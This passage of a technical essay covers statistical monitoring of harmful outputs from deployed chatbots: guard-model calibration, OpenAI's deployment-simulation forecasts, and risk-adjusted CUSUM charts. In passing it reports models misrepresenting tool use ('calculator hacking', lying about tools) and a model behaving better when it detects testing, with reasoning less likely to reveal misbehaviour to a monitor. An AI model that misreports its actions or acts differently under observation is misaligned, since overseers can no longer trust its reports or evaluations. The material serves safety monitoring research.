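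Calibration also varies with the data. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, including their own, on seven datasets. WildGuard had an expected calibration error of 0.02 on a set of answers and 0.24 on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The smaller Granite Guardian model's errors on the same sets were 0.03 and 0.65. The largest Qwen3Guard model was best on average at ranking cases but came eighth for calibration.

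Developers also use guard models to grade answers, and the prompt can distort the number graded harmful. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, Qwen3Guard labeled 42 percentage points more of the answers unsafe, and WildGuard 31 points more. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use a separate template for judging answers, shifted by less than one point. With a grader like Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, the count of harmful outputs would rise when users sent riskier prompts, even if the answers were just as safe. A risk model fitted to the same grader's labels would predict many of these false positives, but they would still add noise that could hide a real change.

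A guard model may also classify harm differently from the developer's rule. Ding, Li and colleagues found in *FlexGuard* that guard models that do well under one level of strictness can do much worse under another.

### From balanced tests to one in 100,000

Researchers often test guard models on data that is about half harmful, so that a model can't score well by giving every case the same label. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) did this with about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. The table shows the results for two general-purpose models used as moderators.

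| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged | 85% | 10% |
| Harmful items missed | 8% | 54% |
| Calibration error, all items | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Calibration error, harmful items | 0.030 | 0.310 |
| Calibration error, harmless items | 0.730 | 0.063 |

If only one item in 100,000 were harmful, the overall error would be almost the same as the error on harmless items. Llama's overall error would double and OLMo's would halve. The best choice of moderator also depends on the share of harmful items. Hu found that OLMo was the best choice when at most 5% of items were harmful, even though it missed more than half of them, because false alarms then outweighed the misses.

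Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant, can improve calibration on balanced data but worsen it when harm is rare. Hu used constants from 2.7 to 9 and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Dividing by these constants pulls every probability towards one half, which helps when half the items are harmful. But a request with a correct probability of 1 in 100,000 has log-odds of −11.5. Dividing by 2.7 gives −4.3, which is a probability of 1.4%, or 1,400 times too high.

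The share of harmful cases also changes what a score means. Lek and colleagues' guard model converts its scores to probabilities assuming that harmful and safe cases are equally common. A score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1 that a case is harmful. If only one case in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%.

That correction is exact only if the safe cases in the test resemble the safe cases in live traffic, and they usually don't. Benchmark designers often choose harmless prompts that look dangerous, but most ordinary requests are more like the recipe question. So the developer has to re-estimate the probabilities from ordinary traffic that has been graded.

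Graders have the same problem. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the figures imply that the AI grader flagged 25 of the 889 answers that one of the two people considered safe, or 2.8%. The audited answers were not typical, since the grader called 15.5% of them harmful, compared with 3.66% of the whole collection. But if the same error rate applied to the whole collection, about 1,100 of the 1,535 harmful labels would be mistakes. If only one answer in 100,000 were truly harmful, that error rate would produce about 2,800 false labels for every real one. A developer would need a stricter grader to recheck every flagged answer.

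A classifier that is too imprecise for blocking can still be good enough for a baseline. LAYA, the tuned classifier that did best from the prompt alone, caught 61% of the harmful cases, and 48% of the cases it flagged were harmful, which implies that it flagged about 2.5% of the safe ones. If one request in 100,000 led to harm, LAYA would flag about 2,500 of every 100,000 requests and catch an average of 0.6 harmful ones. A developer who blocked every flagged request would therefore block about 4,000 requests to prevent one harmful output.

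For a baseline, the developer only needs to know that about one in 4,000 flagged requests leads to harm. The flagged requests would be about 60 times as risky as the others, and the verdict alone would give a discrimination of 0.79, close to the 0.81 of the two-type risk model. These figures depend on LAYA separating ordinary requests as well as it separated the test prompts, about half of which were labeled malicious.

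## 2025 and 2026: Predicted harm rates checked against real traffic

The predictors trained on harmful prompts have not yet been tested on ordinary requests. OpenAI has tested a simpler kind of prediction on ordinary use. It forecast how often new ChatGPT models would break its rules, then counted the violations after release. The forecasts give one rate per category, not a probability for each request, but they help separate the model's effect on violation rates from the effect of the conversations.

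Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking grades these answers using fixed instructions for each category, and the share it labels as violations is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real answers and compare the two rates.

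The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts on 20 April 2026, more than six weeks after the model's release, and first looked at the real rates the next day.

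Here are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
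| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The GPT-5.2 rates come from about 200,000 conversations and the GPT-5.4 rates from about 700,000. The fall in the rate of self-harm violations could easily be chance, since it rests on roughly 10 answers from GPT-5.2 and 26 from GPT-5.4. The rise in the hate rate is unlikely to be chance because it is larger and rests on more answers, roughly 36 from GPT-5.2 and 273 from GPT-5.4.

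### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of release and category, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, correlations with the actual rates, calculated from the published figures, are about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which require no simulation.

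The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

The content forecasts also tended to be too low. Over the 11 content categories, they add up to 221.5 violations per 100,000 answers, while the actual rates add up to 311.5. A developer who used the forecast total as the expected count would have found 41% more violations than expected.

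Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a content category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13.

To compare forecasts of the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues used a score called the binomial negative log-likelihood. For a predicted rate p and K violations among N answers, it is

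loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

and a lower loss means that the observed count is less surprising under the forecast. At low rates, the loss per 100,000 answers is very nearly

predicted rate − observed rate × log(predicted rate),

with both rates per 100,000, apart from a constant that is the same for every forecast. For hate, the forecast of 25.1 gives 25.1 − 39.0 × log 25.1 = −100.6. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 17.8 gives −94.5, so the simulation wins by about 6.

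A forecast of zero would make the loss infinite if even one violation occurred. The team therefore converts counts to rates with (K + ½)/(N + 1), which adds the same half case as Firth's penalty does in a simple regression. If a sample of 200,000 answers contains no violations, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000. When the true rate is 1 per 100,000, a sample of that size will contain no violations about 14% of the time, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of four. Some of the large errors in rare categories may be due to this kind of chance. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

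By this score, simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test of whether it was better).

The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Simulation did worse by about 100 on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, and better by about 97 on lying about tools. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have had the better average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later model, acknowledges that the grader is weak in that category. Over the 11 content categories, the two methods differed by less than 1 in total.

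Simulation tended to predict better than old rates in the categories whose rates had changed more. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. The result for those 11 categories is more relevant to monitoring, because a developer needs a case-mix baseline for months when something has changed.

### The same model on different months' conversations

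A simulated rate can differ from the real one because the conversations differ or because the test environment does. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. Any difference between that simulated rate and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment or from chance. The effect of the changed conversations is the difference between that simulated rate and GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

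The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it sampled answers through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch it has since corrected.

A 2.5-fold effect from changed conversations alone is larger than the doubling that a CUSUM with R = 2 looks for.

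The paper's figures allow a longer comparison. For each release it gives a pair of simulated rates. The second is the forecast, and the first appears to be the older model's rate on the same conversations, though the paper doesn't define it. On that reading, these are the simulated rates of hate per 100,000 answers:

| Model answering | GPT-5 users, Aug–Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 users, Nov–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 users, Dec 2025–Jan 2026 |
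|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2 | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 37.9 | |
| GPT-5.2 | | 27.6 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 25.1 |

Each column uses one set of conversations, and each row uses one model. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the real rate of hate fell from 38.0 to 17.8. In the simulations, changing the model cut the rate by a factor of 1.4 and changing the conversations cut it by a further factor of 1.9, so most of the apparent improvement came from the conversations. When GPT-5.4 arrived, the real rate rose by a factor of 2.2. Changing the model on fixed conversations raised the simulated rate by a factor of 1.8, so most of that increase came from the model.

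These figures depend partly on the version of the pipeline, which the team updated in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, forecast that 99.9534% of answers would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. After the update, the forecast for the same model, using traffic from the same predecessor, was 36.5. The update was meant to make the simulation more realistic, but it moved this forecast further from the actual rate of 63.4.

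That is a 1.28-fold change with the same model. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rates on the two sets of conversations, 29.2 and 37.6, differ 1.29-fold, so a pipeline change could explain the whole difference. Its simulated rates for violent wrongdoing differ 4.2-fold, from 6.2 to 26.2, which looks too large to be caused by a change in users alone.

The evidence for hate is stronger, because two models each gave nearly twice as many hateful answers to conversations from November and December as to those from another period. But the November and December conversations contain earlier answers by GPT-5.1, which may have encouraged more hateful answers later on.

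### Rerunning the reference model

OpenAI's experiments also show how well a baseline without a risk model might work. For this baseline, the frozen reference model answers a sample of today's requests, and its harm rate becomes the expected rate.

The older model has to be rerun for each new comparison. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 answers. In July, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship model, was 8.6. But OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the same simulation, so the traffic, the pipeline or the grading must have changed. A developer who only compared July's forecast with April's would have seen a large improvement that was mostly or entirely an artefact.

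OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparison very close to this baseline. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write the next turn for the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 73 severe cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference model, the expected count E is 73, the observed count O is 34, and O−E is −39. Both counts vary by chance, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(73 + 34), or 10.3, and the improvement is 3.8 standard deviations. A change in case mix can't explain the improvement, because both models were given the same tasks.

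Astra's lower rate of severe flags might also be partly due to test awareness, which may make a model behave better. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among cases where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. The monitor may also have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relies on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information.

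The simulation seems harder to recognise in ordinary chat. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It labelled almost all traditional tests correctly.

Comparing E with O is harder when E comes from a simulation and O from live traffic, because any flaw in the simulated environment looks like a change in the model. For GPT-5.5, the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The differences for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance.

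One possible correction is to scale E by the ratio of real to simulated harm from when the reference model was live. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 56.0, and its simulated rate on the same users' conversations was 37.6. Multiplying the harassment forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 by 56.0/37.6 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But across all nine content categories with published figures, the same correction improves the forecast in four, worsens it in four and makes no difference in one.

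Running both models in the simulation, as OpenAI now does, cancels the errors they share. But the result then describes the simulated model, so it could miss a fault that exists only in the live service, such as a bad change to the system instructions. A developer could avoid simulation by continuing to serve the reference model to a small random share of users. Both models would then run in the same environment with the same mix of cases, and the developer could compare whole conversations. Some users would get the older model, though.

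### Compared with a fitted risk model

Rerunning the reference model costs more for as long as monitoring lasts. Suppose a developer grades N live answers and M answers from the reference model to a random sample of the same period's requests. The expected count is the reference model's harm rate times N, and if nothing has changed,

variance of O−E ≈ E × (1 + N/M).

For the two-type chatbot, with 100,000 live answers and 14.75 expected harmful outputs, the results are:

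| Answers from the reference model | Standard deviation of O−E |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.7 |
| 100,000 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0 |
| Expected count known exactly | 3.8 |

With 10,000 reruns a month, random variation would usually hide even a doubling of harm. A fitted risk model also needs hundreds of thousands of graded answers, but mostly at the start. After that, it can score each new request with little compute.

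Concentrating reruns on risky requests reduces the number needed, as it does with grading. For the two-type chatbot, the best plan uses a quarter of the reruns on the sensitive 5% of requests, which gives the same precision as 1.8 times as many reruns of randomly chosen requests. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* page describes a tool for a similar kind of selection, LASER, which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data to evaluate.

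A rerun also provides less detail. One answer per request gives a good total for a month or a large group of requests, but it doesn't give the probability for each request, which a CUSUM needs for its weights.

Privacy restricts both methods, but it restricts reruns more. To rerun old requests, a developer has to keep entire conversations, whereas with a risk model the developer can score each request on arrival and store only the score. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. An expected rate from such a sample is a fair baseline only for harmful outputs in the same kind of traffic. Removing details can also change the answers. OpenAI suspected that the removal caused some answers to be wrongly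 flagged for fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than the other.

Tools are the biggest difficulty for reruns. If the original answer involved a web search or edits to files, the reference model needs the same web pages and files, and letting it act on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on coding tasks, a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and was asked to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could also consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. In the later test with Astra, the rate was 42.6%.

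A risk model avoids this problem because its only input is the request. The developer can fit it to answers the reference model gave with real tools while in service. However, the input doesn't include what a tool will return, so the risk model may underestimate the risk of requests that lead to a hostile web page.

The two methods work best together. The risk model can estimate the probability of harm for every request, and occasionally rerunning a sample through the reference model can check the predicted total. If the reference model produces 60 harmful outputs on a sample for which the risk model predicts 40, requests have probably become riskier in a way that the risk model misses, and the developer can raise its intercept. Because this correction uses the reference model's outputs, a decline in the monitored model can affect the baseline only through that model's earlier answers in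 the sampled conversations.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't rerun private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. The harm rates in these answers differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

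The predictions were surprisingly accurate given that they drew on WildChat conversations two or three years old, but accuracy varied greatly by category. Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates, with 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to work with tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little work with tools.

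GPT-5.1 nevertheless showed one of those categories, calculator hacking, at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use, although the old conversations came from models that did not do this. Old requests can therefore reveal a new fault if the fault comes from the model and ordinary questions are enough to trigger it.

An outside tester usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In the main study, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

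Predictions from WildChat are off by an average of 2.44-fold, which is too inaccurate to set the expected count for current traffic. WildChat works better as a control, because its requests never change. If a new model version gives more harmful answers to the same 100,000 conversations, riskier users can't be the reason. The developer can then regrade a stored set of old answers to check whether the grader has changed. At GPT-5.4's real rates, 100,000 answers would contain about 63 cases of harassment, which is enough to detect a doubling, but only about four self-harm violations, which is too few to detect one.

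## 2026: A worked chart at reported AI harm rates

A developer who has an expected count can use the heart surgeons' CUSUM to decide when the observed count is too high. Its formulas become much simpler at the harm rates AI developers report, because nearly every request has a risk far below 1%.

### The weights when harm is rare

The scores for a death and for a survival both contain the term log(1 − p + Rp), which equals log(1 + (R−1)p). When p is tiny, this is almost exactly (R−1)p. Every request therefore subtracts about (R−1)p from the chart, and a harmful output also adds log R. Over many requests, the running sum is

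O × log R − (R−1) × E.

With R = 2, that is 0.693 × O − E.

| Case | Risk | Score for a bad outcome, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 5 per 100,000 | 0.6931 |
| Sensitive request | 200 per 100,000 | 0.6911 |
| Heart patient, Parsonnet score 0 | 2.5% | 0.67 |
| Heart patient, Parsonnet score 50 | 54% | 0.26 |

On the AI chart, a harmful answer to a recipe question and a harmful answer to a message about self-harm count the same to within 0.3%, whereas on the surgical chart the death of a low-risk patient counts more than twice as much as the death of a very ill one. The risk model therefore affects the AI chart almost entirely through the expected number of harmful answers.

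*CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to hip implants. Its chart tracks implants continuously, and each implant has a tiny chance of failing on any given day.

### Five days of traffic

Suppose a grader labels 200,000 answers a day from the two-type chatbot. The expected daily count is 29.5 if 5% of requests are sensitive and 49 if 10% are. The unadjusted chart uses 29.5 every day, whatever the share of sensitive requests. The daily counts below are invented. Both charts use R = 2 and a limit of 4.5, taken from the heart surgery study only for illustration.

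| Day | Sensitive share | O | E | O−E | Standard deviation | Unadjusted chart | Adjusted chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 28 | 29.5 | −1.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 33 | 29.5 | +3.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 50 | 49 | +1 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 47 | 49 | −2 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 98 | 49 | +49 | 7.0 | 46.7 | 18.9 |

On day 3 the share of sensitive requests doubles and the model stays the same. The unadjusted sum rises by 50 × 0.693 − 29.5 = 5.2, which is a false alarm. The adjusted sum changes by 50 × 0.693 − 49 = −14.3, so the adjusted chart stays at its floor of zero. On day 5 the model becomes twice as harmful, and the adjusted sum rises by 98 × 0.693 − 49 = 18.9.

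On day 5, O−E is seven standard deviations above zero, so the increase is obvious without a CUSUM. The chart is more useful when there is less data. With 20,000 graded answers a day, the same doubling would add about 5 harmful outputs to an expected 5. That excess is 2.2 standard deviations, so the evidence would have to build up over several days.

The charts in the table update once a day. In a normal month, a daily chart with this limit needs at least 50 harmful outputs in a day to signal from zero, which happens by chance about once in seven years. A chart that updates after every answer can signal on a short run of harmful outputs that occurs by chance within a day, so it gives many more false alarms at the same limit. The figures from here on are for charts that update after every answer.

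### Detection delay and false alarms

Suppose the harm rate rises by the factor R that the chart is looking for. For every harmful output the risk model expects, R now occur on average. They add R log R to the chart, while the expected count subtracts R − 1. The chart therefore needs roughly

h / (R log R − R + 1)

expected harmful outputs to reach its limit. For R = 2 and h = 4.5 this is 4.5 / 0.386, or 11.6. About 23 harmful outputs occur in that time.

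Gomon and colleagues derive a more general version of this formula, which worked quite well in their simulations, especially when failures rose by more than 20%. For a doubling, the formula gives 11.6, while an exact calculation with the simplified weights gives 9.7. The formula's estimates are slightly too high because it ignores the chart's floor at zero.

The next table applies the formula to two of the rates Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in real use, assuming the baseline is correct.

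| Rule | Harmful outputs per 100,000 | Graded answers to detect a doubling | Graded answers between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 315,000 | 9.5 million |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 18,000 | 550,000 |

The last column comes from the same exact calculation, which gives about 350 expected harmful outputs between false alarms. The British heart centre had about 66 deaths a year, so it would take more than five years to reach 350. The chatbot, with 29.5 expected harmful outputs a day, reaches 350 in 12 days, so a limit that suits a hospital is much too low for a busy AI service.

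Raising the limit costs surprisingly little:

| Limit h | Expected harmful outputs between false alarms | Time between false alarms at 29.5 a day | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 350 | 12 days | 9 hours |
| 6.0 | 1,630 | 55 days | 13 hours |
| 7.9 | 11,000 | 1 year | 17 hours |
| 10.8 | 201,000 | 19 years | 23 hours |

Raising the limit by one unit multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only 2.6 expected harmful outputs to the delay. A developer can cut false alarms from one every 12 days to one a year by accepting a delay about seven hours longer.

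The low-risk form also avoids a problem in monitoring surgery. Gomon and colleagues warn that any major change in patients' risks requires a new limit, and Wittenberg measured how much the run length shifts. When every risk is tiny, the wait for a false alarm stays at about 350 expected harmful outputs for any case mix, although the number of days can change. At 49 expected harmful outputs a day, the wait is about 7 days instead of 12.

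### Setting the limit by simulation

The exact calculation assumes that harmful outputs are independent and that the baseline is right. The developer can drop the independence assumption by using simulation. They take a year of real requests with their predicted probabilities and draw a random outcome for each one, as if the model had not changed. They then run the chart on those outcomes and record its highest value. After a few thousand simulated years, they set the limit at the value that only 5% of the maxima exceed, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. For the chatbot, the limit would be close to 10.8.

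Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, describe the two usual criteria for choosing a limit as the average run length and the chance of a false alarm within a set period. For continuous charts, their software simulates limits using the false-alarm criterion because no ready formula for the run length existed. That criterion is also easier to explain to the people who must respond to alarms.

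If a developer tested O−E every week instead of using the chart, and each test had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 73%. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates a chatbot that hallucinates in a steady 28% of conversations. Weekly tests against a threshold of 30% gave false alarms in four of 50 weeks. The library's own monitor, which accounts for repeated testing, gave none.

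That monitor tracks the average rate over all weeks so far, so low early rates dilute a later rise. In the tutorial's other example, the rate began to climb after week 15, but the monitor didn't signal until week 38, when the true rate had reached about 55%. A CUSUM largely avoids this delay because it can't fall below zero. The library also uses 20 human labels a week to correct an AI judge, but at a rate of 1 in 100,000, those labels would reveal almost nothing to correct.

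*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* takes another approach.

This 2025 paper describes a CUSUM that checks whether an AI model's probability forecasts stay calibrated. The CUSUM recalculates its limit at every step to keep the chance of a false signal fixed. The paper's simulations drew predictions evenly between 0 and 1, so they don't show how well the method works when nearly every prediction is below 0.002.

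### How wrong the baseline can be

If the true risk is c times the predicted risk, each expected harmful output moves the chart by c log R − (R−1) on average. This is positive when

c > (R−1) / log R,

which is 1.44 for R = 2. Beyond that point the chart climbs towards its limit even though the model has not changed. The same threshold appears in the work of Gomon and colleagues as the condition for their delay formula to apply.

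The tolerance is 1.23 for R = 1.5 and 1.82 for R = 3. A developer with a poor baseline could therefore set R to 3, but at the same limit the chart would take about twice as long to detect a doubling.

A baseline within the tolerance can still lead to false alarms. The table shows the average time until one occurs when the risk model expects 29.5 harmful outputs a day and the limit is 4.5.

| True risk divided by predicted risk | Average wait for a false alarm |
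|---|---|
| 0.57 | 4.5 years |
| 1.00 | 12 days |
| 1.20 | 3 days |
| 1.41 | 30 hours |
| 1.75 | 12 hours |

A 20% error in the baseline makes false alarms almost four times as frequent. The increase is greater for charts with higher limits. With a limit of 7.9, a correct baseline gives one false alarm a year, but the same 20% error gives one about every 24 days.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how hard it is to stay within the tolerance of 1.44. They were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and in nine of the 20 categories the real rate was more than 1.44 times the forecast. If OpenAI had used the forecasts as baselines, the charts for those nine categories would have risen until they triggered an alarm, even with no further change in the model. For the 11 content categories together, the real rate was 1.41 times the forecast, which is just inside the tolerance but would still cause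 a false alarm every 37 expected harmful outputs.

Predicting too much harm makes the chart slow to detect a real increase. The self-harm forecast was 5.5 per 100,000 and the real rate was 3.7. If the real rate doubled to 7.4, it would be only 1.35 times the forecast, so the chart would still tend to fall and would signal only if harms happened to cluster. With a 1.75-fold overprediction and 29.5 harms expected a day, detecting a doubling takes about 4.4 days on average, compared with 8 hours for a correct baseline.

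### Recalibrating early

A busy service can correct the overall level of its baseline within days. Suppose the risk model predicts 88.5 harmful outputs over three days and 155 occur, a ratio of 1.75 with a 95% margin of about 16% either way. Multiplying every prediction by 1.75 removes most of the error. After two weeks, the margin would be about 7%.

The overall level is also the most important thing to get right. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, simulated 1,000 heart surgery baselines, each fitted to about 50 deaths. They designed every chart to average 1,000 patients between false alarms, but the true averages ranged from 564 to 1,420. When they gave all patients the same risk, leaving just the overall death rate to estimate, the error shrank by only about 10%.

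A developer can raise the limit to allow for the error that remains. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) resample the data behind the baseline many times and refit the baseline to each sample. They use the spread of the results to choose a limit that keeps false alarms as rare as planned with, for example, 90% probability. If the chatbot's baseline is fitted to about two weeks of traffic, containing 400 harmful outputs, the limit for one false alarm a year rises from 7.9 to about 9.0. The higher limit delays detection of a doubling in the harm rate by between two and three hours.

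*Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes a similar simulation that also covers baselines with the wrong form, such as a smooth curve when the true risk changes in steps. Resampling the predicted outcomes alone would not detect this kind of error.

Recalibrating the baseline on the monitored model's answers can hide a decline in that model's safety. The factor of 1.75 might combine a forecast that was too low by a factor of 1.25 with a new model that is 1.4 times as harmful as the reference model. Multiplying the baseline by 1.75 would correct the forecast but also hide the new model's extra harm. Rerunning the reference model on the same requests would show only the forecast error, a factor of 1.25.

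Repeated recalibration is riskier still. If a model becomes 2% more harmful every week and the developer refits the baseline to the previous week, O stays only about 2% above E. For the chatbot, that is 4 more harmful outputs a week than expected, while the standard deviation is 14. After a year the model is 2.8 times as harmful, but the chart has had almost nothing to detect. Steiner and colleagues raised the same objection to the continually updated baseline of the 1998 mortality chart, though they accepted that updating helps when the first estimate is poor.

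*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in simulations of medical risk models. When the shift was small, continual retraining corrected the model quickly, and the chart took much longer to raise an alarm. Retraining was too slow to delay the alarm much when the shift was large. The delay is desirable in this setting because the chart monitors the risk model itself, which retraining repairs.

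### Severity weights

Suppose a chart adds up harm weighted by severity, using the earlier example's weights of 50 for self-harm and 1 for harassment. A harmful output with weight s adds s² to the variance, so the variance of the weighted O−E is the sum of s² × E over the rules.

At GPT-5.4's rates, 100,000 answers give

weighted E = 63.4 × 1 + 3.7 × 50 = 248.4

variance = 63.4 × 1² + 3.7 × 50² = 9,313,

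so the standard deviation is 96.5. If harassment doubles, the total rises by 63.4, or 0.7 standard deviations. On a chart for harassment alone, the same change is 8 standard deviations. If self-harm violations double, the weighted total rises by 185, or 1.9 standard deviations, which is no better than a separate self-harm chart would do. The combined chart is almost a self-harm chart with harassment added as noise.

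Severity weights also replace the likelihood-ratio weights that help a CUSUM detect changes quickly. In the surgical comparison, replacing likelihood-ratio weights with O−E steps more than doubled the time to detect a decline. A developer can instead keep the likelihood-ratio weights and set lower limits for rules that cover more severe harms, which gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

If each rule has its own chart, twenty charts that each give one false alarm a year would together give one about every 18 days. The developer can bring the total back to one a year by raising every limit by log 20, or 3.0. The higher limits delay detection by another 7.8 expected harmful outputs, which for the self-harm rule is about 210,000 more graded answers.

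### Grading some requests more than others

Grading 200,000 answers a day is expensive, so suppose the developer grades all 10,000 answers to sensitive requests and one in ten of the 190,000 answers to ordinary requests. That is 29,000 answers a day, about a seventh of the total.

The developer can chart them in two ways. The first is to count only the graded answers, in both O and E. The expected count is then 20 + 0.95 = 20.95, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The second is to estimate the total for all traffic by counting each harmful answer to an ordinary request ten times. The expected count is then 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 29.5, but the variance is 20 × 1² + 0.95 × 10² = 115 and the standard deviation is 10.7.

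A doubling of harm is a shift of 4.6 standard deviations on the unweighted chart and 2.8 on the weighted one, so the unweighted chart is better for detecting it. With a limit of 4.5, the unweighted chart detects a doubling in about 13 hours, compared with 9 hours if the grader labels everything. The weighted total is still the right figure for reporting how much harm users encounter.

Feng and colleagues found a more extreme version of this difference. In the hospitals they simulated, doctors gave extra treatment to patients the risk model rated high-risk, so only the untreated patients showed whether the predictions were right. One chart weighted each untreated patient by one divided by their chance of going untreated. When doctors relied heavily on the model, that chart never detected the problem, even with the true chances. A chart that compared outcomes with predictions among the untreated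 patients did much better when doctors relied on the model less, and it still worked when they relied on it heavily.

The unweighted comparison is valid if the choice of answers to grade depends only on information in the risk model. Feng and colleagues also prove that it can be valid when the selection is biased, if the bias stays constant over time. A developer who grades answers because users complained breaks the first condition, since complaints depend partly on whether the answer was harmful. The bias would probably not stay constant either, because a news story about the chatbot could double the number of complaints.

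If a filter blocks some requests before the model answers, the developer can leave those requests out of both O and E. But if the filter reads the answers and blocks the harmful ones, the remaining answers will look safe even when the model has got worse, so the grader has to label answers before the filter acts.

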